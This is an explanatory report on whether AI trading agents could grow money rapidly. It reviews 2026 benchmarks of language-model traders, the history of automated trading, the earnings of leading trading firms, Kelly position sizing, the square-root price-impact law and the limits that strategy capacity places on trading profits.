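A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Language models forecast such events quite well. *The Market Is the Reward* cites a three-month tournament in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people.

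A forecaster that is only as good as the crowd doesn't make money, though, because the price already reflects the crowd's forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and traders can buy the contract at 61 cents or sell it at 59. A model's estimates are right on average but vary a little, so it buys when it estimates 65% and sells when it estimates 55%. The contract is worth 60 cents, so the model loses an average of one cent on either trade. To make a profit, a forecaster has to beat the price by more than the cost of trading.

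*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could search the web and keep notes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. Models that did more research did no better.

On another exchange, Polymarket, the same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks. They could choose any market there, while on Kalshi they had to use a fixed list. Being able to skip bets may therefore matter a lot. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 6.02% on Polymarket, but it traded with pretend money and for only three days.

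The size of the bets matters too. A standard formula, the Kelly criterion, gives the fraction of one's money to bet as

(p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is the trader's estimate of the probability and q is the price. If a contract costs 40 cents and the trader thinks its chance is 50%, the formula says to bet a sixth of the money. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built a program called Raven-Agent that bets a quarter of this amount, because the model's estimate may be wrong. Fixed rules outside the model also reject risky trades. Using the same set of forecasts, they compared several ways to bet:

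| Betting rule | Return on money bet |
|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that disagrees with the price | −10.7% |
| More money the larger the disagreement | −55.5% |
| $10 on forecasts that pass Raven-Agent's checks | −4.7% |
| The same checks, with a quarter of the Kelly amount | +15.9% |

The huge loss in the second row suggests that the model was most wrong when it disagreed most with the market. Its forecasts were poor, with an average squared error of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Good betting rules can limit the losses from poor forecasts, but they can't make the forecasts more accurate. The gain in the last row was $131 on 42 trades, which could easily be luck. Raven-Agent has also made $53.92 with real money, on 20 predictions.

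### The paper account that made 34.5%

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most impressive results of 2026. Its paper-trading account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August, while SPY gained 14.4%. The trading system combines language models, which read company and economic news, with fixed rules for choosing stocks.

However, the language models played no part in this result, because the account ran on its backup rules the whole time. These rules bought the ten or so stocks that had risen most over the previous one to three months, a method similar to the trend-following rule that did so well in rta-bench-1. The account also fell 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for SPY. Its Sharpe ratio, which adjusts the return for variability, was lower than SPY's.

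Jia and colleagues then simulated the system with and without the language models. The main versions returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. The version that let a model decide how much cash to hold did best, but simply keeping 5% in cash did about as well. The simulation also overstated returns, making 25.8 percentage points more than the actual paper account over the same dates.

### Other favourable results

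JPMorgan tested eight agents that move money between investments as market conditions change. In historical simulations, all eight beat both the bank's own rules-based model and a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Skill could explain this result, but so could the agents remembering what happened in that period, or holding more shares in a rising market. The bank's strategists warned that the simulations don't prove that AI can consistently beat the market, and said they were wary of letting an agent make these decisions.

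Researchers at Tsinghua University hid the identities of Chinese stocks so that AI models couldn't rely on what they remembered about them. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports that from the start of 2024 to April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% and another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%, while the Chinese index returned 36.9%. Wang, citing the same research, says that market and style exposure accounted for most of the agents' returns.

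Elm Wealth, an investment firm, gave AI models old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and asked them to bet on how markets had reacted. Hong reports that Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions and that ChatGPT did so in 63%. Grok roughly matched the humans and Gemini did worse. The models may have memorized what markets did on some of these days, but the result suggests that the best models are quite good at judging how news affects markets.

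They also bet far too much. Their average positions in shares were 7 to 12 times their money. At 12 times, a fall of 8.3% loses everything, and the US stock market has moved by more than 9% in a day seven times since 2000. The models could explain the Kelly criterion but did not apply it. In a side experiment to rta-bench-1, however, Wang let three models borrow enough to double their positions, and none of them did. How much risk a model takes evidently depends heavily on how the test is set up.

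Clear instructions can help with this. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it reduced the share of money it held in stocks by about 30 percentage points in every comparison. But models differ in how well they follow instructions. *LiveMACE* (2026) had five models trade with simulated money for a month and scored how well they followed the rules on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and Qwen3-Max scored 0.61.

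### No edge shown, or no edge possible?

These tests mostly concern general-purpose models with a short prompt and the same information as everyone else, but some trading firms that train their own models on their own data earn a great deal. An LLM agent with private data, a faster news feed or a well-tested strategy might also do well. Wang says that rta-bench-1 did not test such systems.

The strongest models of autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, also seem to have no public trading record yet in shares, crypto or prediction markets. In rta-bench-1, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average return in both 2026 and 2020. This might hint that better models trade better, but Sonnet had only one blind run per period, too few to distinguish skill from luck.

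Andon Labs, a research group, had each of the three flagships run five small online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 of real money apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is very little time to build a business, and the result is almost no evidence of how well the models trade.

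The existing tests are better at ruling out a large advantage than a small one. If an agent had a true alpha of 5% a year and its returns varied as much as those in rta-bench-1, it would take about eight years of results from a single account to prove it. Most of these studies could therefore miss a modest skill, but they would detect the 2% a day from the argument for rapid enrichment. Over the 57 days of Prediction Arena, that return would have turned $10,000 into about $30,900, while the six models finished with between $6,900 and $8,400.

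## How long did computers take to take over trading, and how much do the leading firms earn?

General-purpose language models have shown no clear advantage in trading tests, but Jane Street, a firm that trains its own models, now earns more from trading than any Wall Street bank. It took 25 years to reach that position, and computers had already been replacing people on trading floors for decades. This history is a rough test of the idea that an AI could take over the markets within months.

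### From the trading floor to the screen

In the mid-1960s, people agreed on trades face to face on exchange floors. Computers took over in stages, first displaying prices, then matching buyers with sellers, and eventually deciding what to buy and sell.

The first electronic share trade took place around 1968 at the Pacific Coast Stock Exchange, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. Bill Lupien, an official there, traded shares in Occidental Petroleum on a new system for very small orders. Packt's *History of HFT* dates Instinet, another electronic system, to 1969 and the Nasdaq market to 1971. But Nasdaq at first only displayed dealers' prices, and people still traded by telephone. It first executed trades electronically in 1984, according to the SEC Historical Society, and only for orders of fewer than 1,000 shares in 25 companies. Full automation came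 after the crash of October 1987.

Futures followed a similar path. Gorham (2011) lists Intex, which opened in October 1984, as the first fully electronic derivatives exchange, followed by exchanges in New Zealand and Sweden in 1985. Chicago had the largest futures markets, but its electronic platform, Globex, did not open until 1992, five years after work on the idea began, according to Axcera's *How The First Electronic Trading Platform Changed Everything*.

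A single exchange could switch much faster than this. London moved share trading to screens in 1986, and Financial History (2011) illustrates the abrupt change with photographs of the trading floor from the day before the switch and the day of the switch.

### How long programs took to do most of the trading

In 1987 the trader Thomas Peterffy wired a computer directly into a Nasdaq terminal and let it trade by itself. According to an anonymous essay, *Previous Attempts To Regulate Automation*, a Nasdaq official objected that all orders had to come through the keyboard and gave him a week to comply, so his engineers built a machine with rubber fingers to type the orders.

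According to most industry estimates, high-frequency traders reached half of US share trading around 2008, and Bostrom put them above half in 2014. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), studied 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 and found that the proportion of automatic orders had grown. Gizmodo reported from the same study that at least 70% of trades were automated in every group of futures except livestock.

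Currency trading changed more quickly. Banks had traded with one another on the electronic market EBS since 1993, but programs did almost none of that trading in 2003. Federal Reserve economists found that by the end of 2007, a program was on at least one side of about 60% of euro-dollar trades.

| Market | Starting point | Programs in the majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | Peterffy's computer, 1987 | Around 2008 | About 21 years |
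| US futures | Globex opens, 1992 | 2018 at the latest | At most 26 years |
| Currencies, on EBS | Almost no trading by programs, 2003 | 2007 | About 4 years |

Much of the delay came from exchanges having to build electronic markets first and officials having to drop rules like the one about the keyboard. It had little to do with how well the programs traded. Automated trading also came late to the smaller markets. Markets Media (2017) reported that it increased dramatically in dairy, grain and livestock futures only between 2014 and 2016.

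Most markets are already electronic, so the four years computers took to take over currency trading are probably a better guide for AI than the two decades they took in shares. At that pace a takeover would still take years, and the earlier programs belonged to many competing banks and funds.

The percentages also overstate how many decisions machines make. If a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares and a program splits the sale into 5,000 small orders, all 5,000 count as automated, although a person made the only important decision.

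### What the leading firms earn

Trading firms usually report net trading revenue, which is what they earn from trading after direct trading costs but before pay, technology and tax. The three leaders had these results:

| Firm | Founded | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2000 | $39.6 billion | Over $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | 2002 | $12.3 billion | Over $21 billion by the end of September |
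| Citadel Securities | 2002 | $12.2 billion | Over $15 billion by the end of September |

None of the three firms publishes full accounts, so these figures come from journalists who relied on documents and unnamed sources. The 2025 totals are from Sen (2026), published by Reuters in April. The newer figures are from Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*; Davies (2026), *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*; and Sing Tao Daily (2026), *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*. Hudson River's founding date is calculated from the firm's age as reported in Disruption Banking (2025).

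Jane Street, with only 3,500 employees, took in about $11 million per employee in 2025. Its trading revenue was 11% higher than that of JPMorgan, its nearest rival, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Citadel Securities comes closer to dominating a market, if that means doing most of the trading. Sing Tao Daily reports that it handles more than a third of ordinary American investors' share trades.

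The imagined trader who starts with $1 million and makes 2% a day would have $39.6 billion after 2.1 years. Jane Street was 25 years old when it first earned that much in a year. But recent growth has been much faster than a 25-year average suggests. Hudson River's revenue about doubled between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, then more than quadrupled by the second quarter of 2026, for an increase of about eightfold in two years. The firm was already 22 years old at the start of that period.

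Hudson River also earns a very high return on its money. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026) says the firm made a profit of about $4.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with about $20 billion of trading capital. The profit was 21% of that capital, or 0.3% per trading day. The return on the owners' own money may have been higher, since the firm also borrows. A trader that earned 21% every quarter and reinvested everything would more than double its money in a year, far short of the 147-fold gain from earning 2% a day.

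These earnings are better evidence that trading can produce wealth quickly than any result from the tests of language models, because they involve large amounts of real money. However, the first quarter of 2026 was unusually good, and we can't infer from a high average return how much the next billion dollars would earn.

### What the revenue figures include

The three firms took in about $64 billion in 2025, roughly 13 times the estimated value of all latency arbitrage in the world's stock markets in 2018. Even allowing for seven years of growth, latency arbitrage can account for only a small part of that $64 billion.

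Market making is the best-known part of Jane Street's business. The firm collects the spread on trades in shares, exchange-traded funds, bonds, options, commodities and currencies. It also makes longer bets. In May, Sen (2026) credited part of the firm's record first quarter, when it took in $16.1 billion, to positions held for several minutes to days. Another part of the firm works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months.

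Jane Street's revenue also includes gains on investments in other companies, such as the AI laboratory Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. For example, if its stake in Anthropic rises in value from $2 billion to $3 billion, the firm can record $1 billion of revenue without making a trade. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reported a gain of about $830 million on private companies and funds in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the gain came from Anthropic, and it made up about 12% of the quarter's revenue.

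Nobody outside the firm seems to have a similar breakdown for the whole of 2025 or for 2026. The investments can also lower the total, and they contributed to a loss of about $15 billion in July 2026. The $40 billion is the total after that loss.

Net trading revenue is also much higher than profit. Jane Street's first-quarter profit was $10.3 billion, or 64% of its revenue. Citadel Securities paid its staff an average of more than $2 million each in 2025, according to Davies.

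### Why market makers did well while quantitative funds struggled

Quantitative funds also let computers choose their trades, and they hire the same kinds of mathematicians and physicists. But they mostly invest clients' money for days or months at a time, and Davies calls 2026 "pretty miserable" for them because prices moved a great deal without a consistent direction.

Suppose a share repeatedly falls from $100 to $98 and then returns to $100. A market maker that buys from worried investors at $98 and sells to optimistic ones at $100 makes $2 a share each time. A trend-following fund that sells at $98 after the fall and buys back at $100 after the recovery loses $2 a share. If the share had kept falling to $90, the market maker would have been left holding shares it bought at $98, and the fund would have benefited from selling.

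Price swings became extreme late in the year, with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, moving by 3 to 6% on some days, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Funds that automatically hold fewer shares when prices swing more had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October. These funds follow their rule regardless of where they expect prices to go, so their losses are weak evidence of whether a computer can forecast.

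Market-neutral funds, which try not to depend on the market's direction, also did badly. An index of these funds, many of them quantitative, lost 2.48% in October, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The S&P 500 lost 0.87% that month.

Human stock pickers, by contrast, were still up 14.3% for the year in mid-October, according to Goldman Sachs data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Many owned AI companies, so some of that gain probably came from factor exposure. Still, these results offer little evidence that machines generally outperform human investors.

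### The Chinese boom

In China, quantitative funds beat human managers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), which credits their use of AI. One quantitative firm, Lingjun, returned more than 70% on average. Investors poured in money, and by July 2026 quantitative funds held more than 2.6 trillion yuan, over twice as much as a year earlier and about a third of the Chinese hedge fund industry's assets. Ubiquant raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund within hours.

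Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports on six kinds of quantitative fund that buy shares and do not bet against any. All six fell by more than 10% in October, which left each down at least 6% for the year. Funds that track the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, lost 16.7% that month.

Most of these losses came from the fall in the market, as China's benchmark index had its worst month in more than a decade. A fund that loses 13% while its index loses 20% has still chosen its shares well. But in October all six kinds of fund also did worse than their indexes, by up to 4.4 percentage points. Some were still ahead of their indexes over the year, and funds linked to the CSI 2000, an index of even smaller companies, were ahead by 18.5 points.

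That lead is large enough to suggest that the funds were skilled at choosing small Chinese shares, although ten months is a short record and the fund group may not be typical. It isn't evidence that the funds could predict the crash.

### How much of the success is due to AI?

The leading firms use AI in their trading. Hudson River Trading's *Machine Learning at HRT* calls deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "core to our trading". According to a summary of a podcast interview, Odd Lots' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025), large AI models drive the firm's entire strategy and learn mainly from raw records of offers and trades. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* also says that neural networks drive its strategies. Jane Street's In Young Cho, who helps lead its machine-learning research, discusses the firm's move from simple linear models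 to neural networks in an episode of its podcast, Signals and Threads' *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025).

But using AI everywhere doesn't show how much it earns. The sudden growth of 2026 is weak evidence as well, because nearly everyone who trades for a living had a good second quarter:

| Trading revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Hudson River Trading | More than +300% |
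| Citadel Securities | More than +200% |
| JPMorgan, shares only | +86% |
| JPMorgan, all trading | +36% |
| Virtu | +31% |

The Citadel Securities figure comes from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026), JPMorgan's results from Quartz (2026), and Virtu's from Chmiel's *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (2026).

Volatile markets helped all of these firms, but that doesn't explain why Hudson River's revenue more than quadrupled while Virtu's rose by less than a third. Better AI, larger positions, longer holding periods or a luckier choice of markets may each account for some of the difference, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

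In the next quarter, Citadel Securities' revenue fell from $7.3 billion to about $3.4 billion. Hudson River's fell from $11.4 billion to between $3 billion and $4 billion, judging by its nine-month total. Their models presumably did not get worse over the summer, when Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* (2026) described Hudson River as spending heavily on AI. So market conditions probably explain most of the jump in the spring. AI may still be the reason these firms earn billions even in an ordinary quarter.

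A trading firm could fairly easily measure how much its AI contributes. It could randomly split 2,000 stocks into two equal groups, then trade one group with its newest model and the other with the simple formulas it used ten years ago. If the first group earned $1.5 million a day after costs and the second earned $1 million on the same capital, the new model would account for a third of the first group's income. Firms very likely run tests like this, but they have no reason to publish them.

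Even this test would overstate how much richer AI has made the firm. Hudson River says on its page that competitors adapt to its behaviour and train against its latest models. If every rival also has a better model, formulas that did well ten years ago will do badly now, and the firm may need its new model just to keep its old income, as firms in a speed race need faster machines to keep theirs.

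Regulators could get closer to an answer with trading records that name the firms. They could compare each firm's profits before and after a large investment in computing, as Baron and colleagues did with the faster connections in Stockholm, and check whether its rivals' profits fell by the same amount. An unplanned failure at a data centre would provide even better evidence because, like the rain in Ohio, it would come at a time the firms hadn't chosen.

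## How fast could a far better trader grow before its own trades stopped paying?

At 1% a day, money grows a thousandfold in about 694 trading days, or two and three-quarter years. At 5% a day, it takes about 142 trading days. At 0.3% a day, Hudson River Trading's rate in early 2026, it would take about nine years.

These figures assume, as the argument for rapid enrichment does, that the last dollar earns as much as the first.

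### How fast skill alone would let a trader grow

A trader with a real advantage can still go broke by betting too much. Losing 50% and then gaining 50% leaves only 75% of the original money. The Kelly criterion, which Raven-Agent used to size its bets on prediction markets, also tells a trader how large its positions should be. Suppose a strategy earns an average of m a year above the safe interest rate, with a volatility of σ, and the trader's positions are worth L times its own money. In the long run, the money grows faster than the safe rate by

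L × m − L² × σ²/2

The second term is the growth lost to variability. It rises with the square of L, so growth peaks at L = m/σ² and then declines. At the peak, the growth rate is m²/2σ², which is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. Doubling the Sharpe ratio therefore quadruples the maximum growth rate. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) extends this relationship to whole portfolios.

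| Sharpe ratio | Who has it | $1 after a year of maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | US stock market in the long run | $1.05 |
| 1.6 | Median high-frequency trader in Stockholm | $3.60 |
| 3.2 | A trader that makes 2% a day | About $150 |
| 4.3 | Median high-frequency trader in Chicago | About $10,000 |

The amounts exclude the risk-free interest rate. No firm has grown ten-thousandfold in a year. Earning the 2% a day from the LessWrong exchange requires a lower Sharpe ratio than the median trader had in the Chicago futures study, so a lack of skill can't be what prevents such growth.

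Part of the explanation is that following the Kelly rule would mean taking extreme risks. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) points out that at maximum growth, a portfolio's volatility equals its Sharpe ratio. With a ratio of 4.3, volatility would be 430% a year, or typical daily swings of 27%. A trader that earns 22% a year on its positions would need positions worth 84 times its money, and a 1.2% loss on them would wipe it out. According to *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025), any chance of such a loss makes the long-run growth rate minus infinity.

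Traders also have to estimate their true edge. Under the formula in *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a trader whose estimation error is as large as its true edge gets no growth from betting the full Kelly amount and does best betting half of it.

But caution isn't enough of an explanation, because even positions of only ten times the trader's money, about what the Chicago exchange's deposit rules allowed, would have multiplied that money nearly eightfold a year. At that rate, $15 million would have grown to more than $450 billion in five years. The formula gives such high growth because it assumes that positions a thousand times as large would do just as well as the small ones that produced these Sharpe ratios.

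### Why a perfectly informed trader stops halfway

The classic explanation of price impact comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. Kyle's model has an insider who knows exactly what a share will be worth, noise traders who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of everyone's orders. Heavy buying might come from the insider, so they raise the price in proportion to it:

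price = starting price + λ × net purchases

Here λ is half the uncertainty about the share's value, divided by the typical amount of noise trading. Suppose the share starts at $50, its value typically turns out to be $2 higher or lower, and noise traders typically buy or sell a net 100,000 shares. Then λ is one cent per 1,000 shares.

Suppose the insider knows that the share is worth $54. Buying 200,000 shares raises the price from $50 to $52 on average, and the insider makes $2 on each share, or $400,000. Buying 300,000 would raise the price to $53 and reduce the profit to $300,000. In this model, the insider always does best by pushing the price halfway to the true value.

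As with the drug company's shares, more money or intelligence wouldn't increase the insider's profit, but more noise trading to hide in would. Twice as much noise trading would double the profit to $800,000. When Kyle let the insider trade repeatedly, the insider spread out the purchases, and by the end of trading the price reflected everything the insider knew.

### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order twice as large moves the price twice as much. In real markets it moves the price only about 1.4 times as much, because impact follows the square root of the order's size:

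impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the total amount traded that day, and Y a number close to one. If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and Y is one, buying 1% of the daily volume raises the price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this law on the orders of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent from the data, where 0.5 means a square root and 1 matches Kyle's model. It averaged 0.489 across 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock in one of two periods. The same method gave 0.489 on simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the small difference came from the method. The average was also close to 0.5 when they measured 1,293 traders separately.

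Other markets give similar results. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, found an exponent of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures orders from one investment firm. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found 0.50 for Apple shares, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.66. The public data didn't identify the traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order.

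The value of Y is less certain. It averaged 0.84 in Tokyo when Sato and Kanazawa measured it stock by stock, and 1.5 when they measured it trader by trader. Vasaikar got 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for wrongly grouped trades.

A trader can't reduce its impact much by hiding its intentions or trading slowly. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) randomly reassigned the Tokyo trades to imaginary traders and found that the resulting fake orders had the same impact as real ones. Prices evidently react to orders whether or not the people behind them know anything. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) write that an order has essentially the same impact whether it is traded slowly enough to make up 0.1% of trading while it lasts or fast enough to make up 1%.

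Researchers still disagree about what causes the law. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives it from other traders' efforts to remove predictable patterns from prices. Bouchaud and colleagues object that these traders would have to recognise which anonymous orders came from the same source, and they think the law has more to do with the volumes that buyers and sellers must exchange. The dispute hardly affects the estimated cost of a trade, but it affects how confident one can be that a cleverer trader could never find a way around the law.

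### The best size for one trade

Suppose an AI predicts that a share will gain 0.5%. The share's daily volatility is 2%, $1 billion of it trades each day, and Y is one. The simplest model charges the impact on the whole order:

profit = Q × (0.5% − 2% × √(Q / $1 billion))

| Order | Impact | Profit | Profit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | $4,400 | 0.44% |
| $10 million | 0.20% | $30,000 | 0.30% |
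| $27.8 million | 0.33% | $46,300 | 0.17% |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | $0 | 0% |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −$132,000 | −0.13% |

An order of about $28 million is the most profitable, earning about $46,000. The strategy's capacity, the most money it can use before price impact removes the profit, is $62.5 million.

Hey and colleagues derived a general rule for the best size. Under the square-root law, a trader should keep buying until impact has used up two thirds of the predicted gain. If a is the predicted gain, then

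Yσ√(Q/V) = 2a/3, so Q = V × (2a/3Yσ)²

The trader keeps the remaining third of the gain on each dollar, so the profit is

Q × a/3 = (4/27) × V × a³ / (Y²σ²)

In this model, profit grows with the cube of the predicted gain until the orders become too large for the market. If the AI becomes twice as good at predicting, so that it can predict a gain of 1% instead of 0.5%, its best order is four times as large and each dollar earns twice as much. Its profit is therefore eight times as large, about $370,000. This is a good argument against sceptics who say that the returns to intelligence must diminish.

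### What the simple model omits

The result changes considerably with the assumptions. If Y is 1.5 instead of one, the best profit falls to about $21,000. The model also applies the full price impact to every dollar traded, but a trader that buys in small pieces pays less for the early ones. If the average price includes only two thirds of the final impact, the best order is $62.5 million and the profit is about $104,000. In all these versions, the best profit grows with the cube of the predicted gain, so doubling the gain multiplies the profit by eight.

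The trader also has to sell. If it sells immediately, it pushes the price down and loses money to price impact a second time, which reduces its maximum profit to about $11,600. Waiting helps because impact fades. In the futures orders that Hey and colleagues studied, much of it faded within a fraction of a day. But a trader that keeps buying prevents the price from falling back. Bonart estimates that a trader who accounts for 1 to 2% of daily trading moves the price by about a quarter of a typical day's movement after a week, and about a whole day's movement after three months.

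The trader also pays the spread and trading fees. If it overestimates its own price impact, it trades too little and misses some profit. Hey and colleagues found that a trader can lose money even when its price predictions are correct if it underestimates the impact of large orders or thinks that impact fades faster than it does.

Some estimates cover whole strategies. *Alpha-R1* (2025) uses the square-root law to estimate a practical ceiling of about 100 million yuan ($14 million) for a system in which a language model helps choose ten Chinese shares at a time. At that size, impact would cost about 7% a year. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) estimates that a strategy in gold futures, a far larger market, could use hundreds of millions of dollars. It subtracts impact from the Kelly growth formula, so growth peaks at a smaller size than it would if risk were the only limit.

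### Competition for the same mistakes

The example so far has only one AI trading on the opportunity. If four equally good AIs each send a $27.8 million order for the same share, together they raise its price by 0.67%, and each loses $46,300 instead of making the $46,300 it expected.

Some profit has to remain to pay for research, and Grossman and Stiglitz worked out how much in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's value. As more of them do, everyone else can learn more from the price, and each informed trader gains less. Traders keep buying information until it is worth no more than it costs.

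Suppose research on a company costs each trading firm $1 million a year. One firm that does the research could take $5 million a year from other traders, two could take $4 million between them, and three could take $3 million. With three, each firm only breaks even, so no fourth one joins. Now AI cuts the cost of research to $500,000 for every firm. A fourth firm joins, the four share $2 million, and again nobody makes a net profit. If only one of the original three firms had this AI, it would gain $500,000 a year from the lower cost. To gain much more, it would need to learn things that the other firms can't.

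It is hard to measure how long rivals take to copy a successful strategy, but easier to see what happens when more money goes into similar strategies. Forsberg, Gallagher and Warren (2022), in *Capacity Constraints in Hedge Funds*, found that hedge funds did worse when funds with similar strategies managed more money in total. A fund's own size had no consistent effect. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) estimates that the cost of price impact alone was too small to explain the collapse in profits from following short-term trends. An AI could therefore lose its profits because other traders have changed their behaviour, even if it stays well below its best size.

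### Skilled funds with ordinary returns

Investors can also give a successful trader too much money. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) uses this to explain why investors pay fund managers so well even though their funds don't beat the market on average. Suppose a manager can beat the market by 10% a year with a very small fund, but loses one percentage point of this advantage for each $100 million the fund holds. At $500 million, the fund beats the market by 5%, or $25 million a year, but at $900 million it beats the market by only 1%, or $9 million a year.

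If the manager charges a fee of 5%, investors will add money until the fund reaches $500 million. At that size, investors do no better than the market after the fee, and the manager collects the whole $25 million. Investors therefore can't tell from their returns that the manager is very skilled. An AI that traded its own money would not have to share the profit with investors, but it would face the same maximum of $25 million.

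Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model incorrectly treats funds that are larger or smaller than the best size, and proposes an alternative. An early version of *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* directly challenged the idea that size hurts returns. It compared nearly identical mutual funds on opposite sides of a Morningstar rating cut-off. The higher-rated funds received more money, but the paper found little evidence that this reduced their returns.

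Hedge funds' returns seem to fall much faster with size than mutual funds' do. In *Value Creation in the Hedge Fund Industry*, Ardia and Barras (2024) studied 2,517 hedge funds from 1994 to 2020. The average fund had an alpha of 12.5% a year before fees on its first dollar. Each additional $10 million reduced the fund's alpha by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in mutual funds. Ardia and Barras attribute most of the difference to hedge funds' borrowing, which increases both the first-dollar alpha and the decline.

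The average hedge fund created only $5.7 million a year beyond what investors could have earned from standard strategies. The funds that created the most value did not have the highest excess returns on the first dollar invested, because the most profitable ideas tended to be the hardest to scale up. Ardia and Barras also estimated that funds were, on average, about twice their best size. So a trader that makes 2% a day on $1 million may be using a strategy that would fail with $1 billion.

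### How much money is there to win?

Before costs, active investors as a group earn the same return as the market, so one can beat the market only if others trail it. Alpha Architect sets out this argument, which comes from the economist William Sharpe.

*Presidential Address* (French, 2008) estimated that from 1980 to 2006, Americans trying to beat the stock market spent 0.67% of its value per year more on fees, expenses and trading costs than they would have spent by simply holding the market. In 2006 this came to $102 billion, according to the Tuck School of Business. At the same rate, it would be $268 billion a year for a market worth $40 trillion, about the size of the US stock market at the end of 2022. Much of this money goes to fund managers and brokers rather than to better traders, and cheap index funds may have reduced the percentage since 2006.

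*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading records of every investor in Taiwan. Trading cost individual investors 3.8 percentage points of return a year, equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP, while institutions gained 1.5 points. Some of the individuals' losses went to commissions and taxes rather than to other traders, but the result still shows that ordinary people can keep losing very large sums to professionals.

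The imagined trader that starts with $1 million and makes 2% a day would have about $53 billion after 2.2 years. To keep making 2% a day, it would then need to earn profits at a rate of $268 billion a year, as much as the estimated cost of active investing in US shares. A month later, it would need about 50% more, so other people would have to lose money to it faster and faster, even though they could see it was winning.

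Trading profits could exceed the estimated cost of active investing, since a better trader could also profit from mistakes that nobody exploits today. But there is no reason for those mistakes to grow by 2% a day.

### The Medallion fund

The best real example of a far better trader is the Medallion fund, which mathematician Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, runs with computer models. Before fees, it averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. At that rate, $10 million would have grown to about $67 trillion over those 31 years.

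Medallion instead stayed at around $10 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that Simons thought its trading algorithms wouldn't work if the fund got too large. The fund stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors altogether in 2005, and paid out its profits every year. By then the investors were the firm's own employees, who would have gained by leaving their profits in the fund if it could have earned another 66% on them. The size limit is therefore better evidence about capacity than any statement from a fund trying to attract clients.

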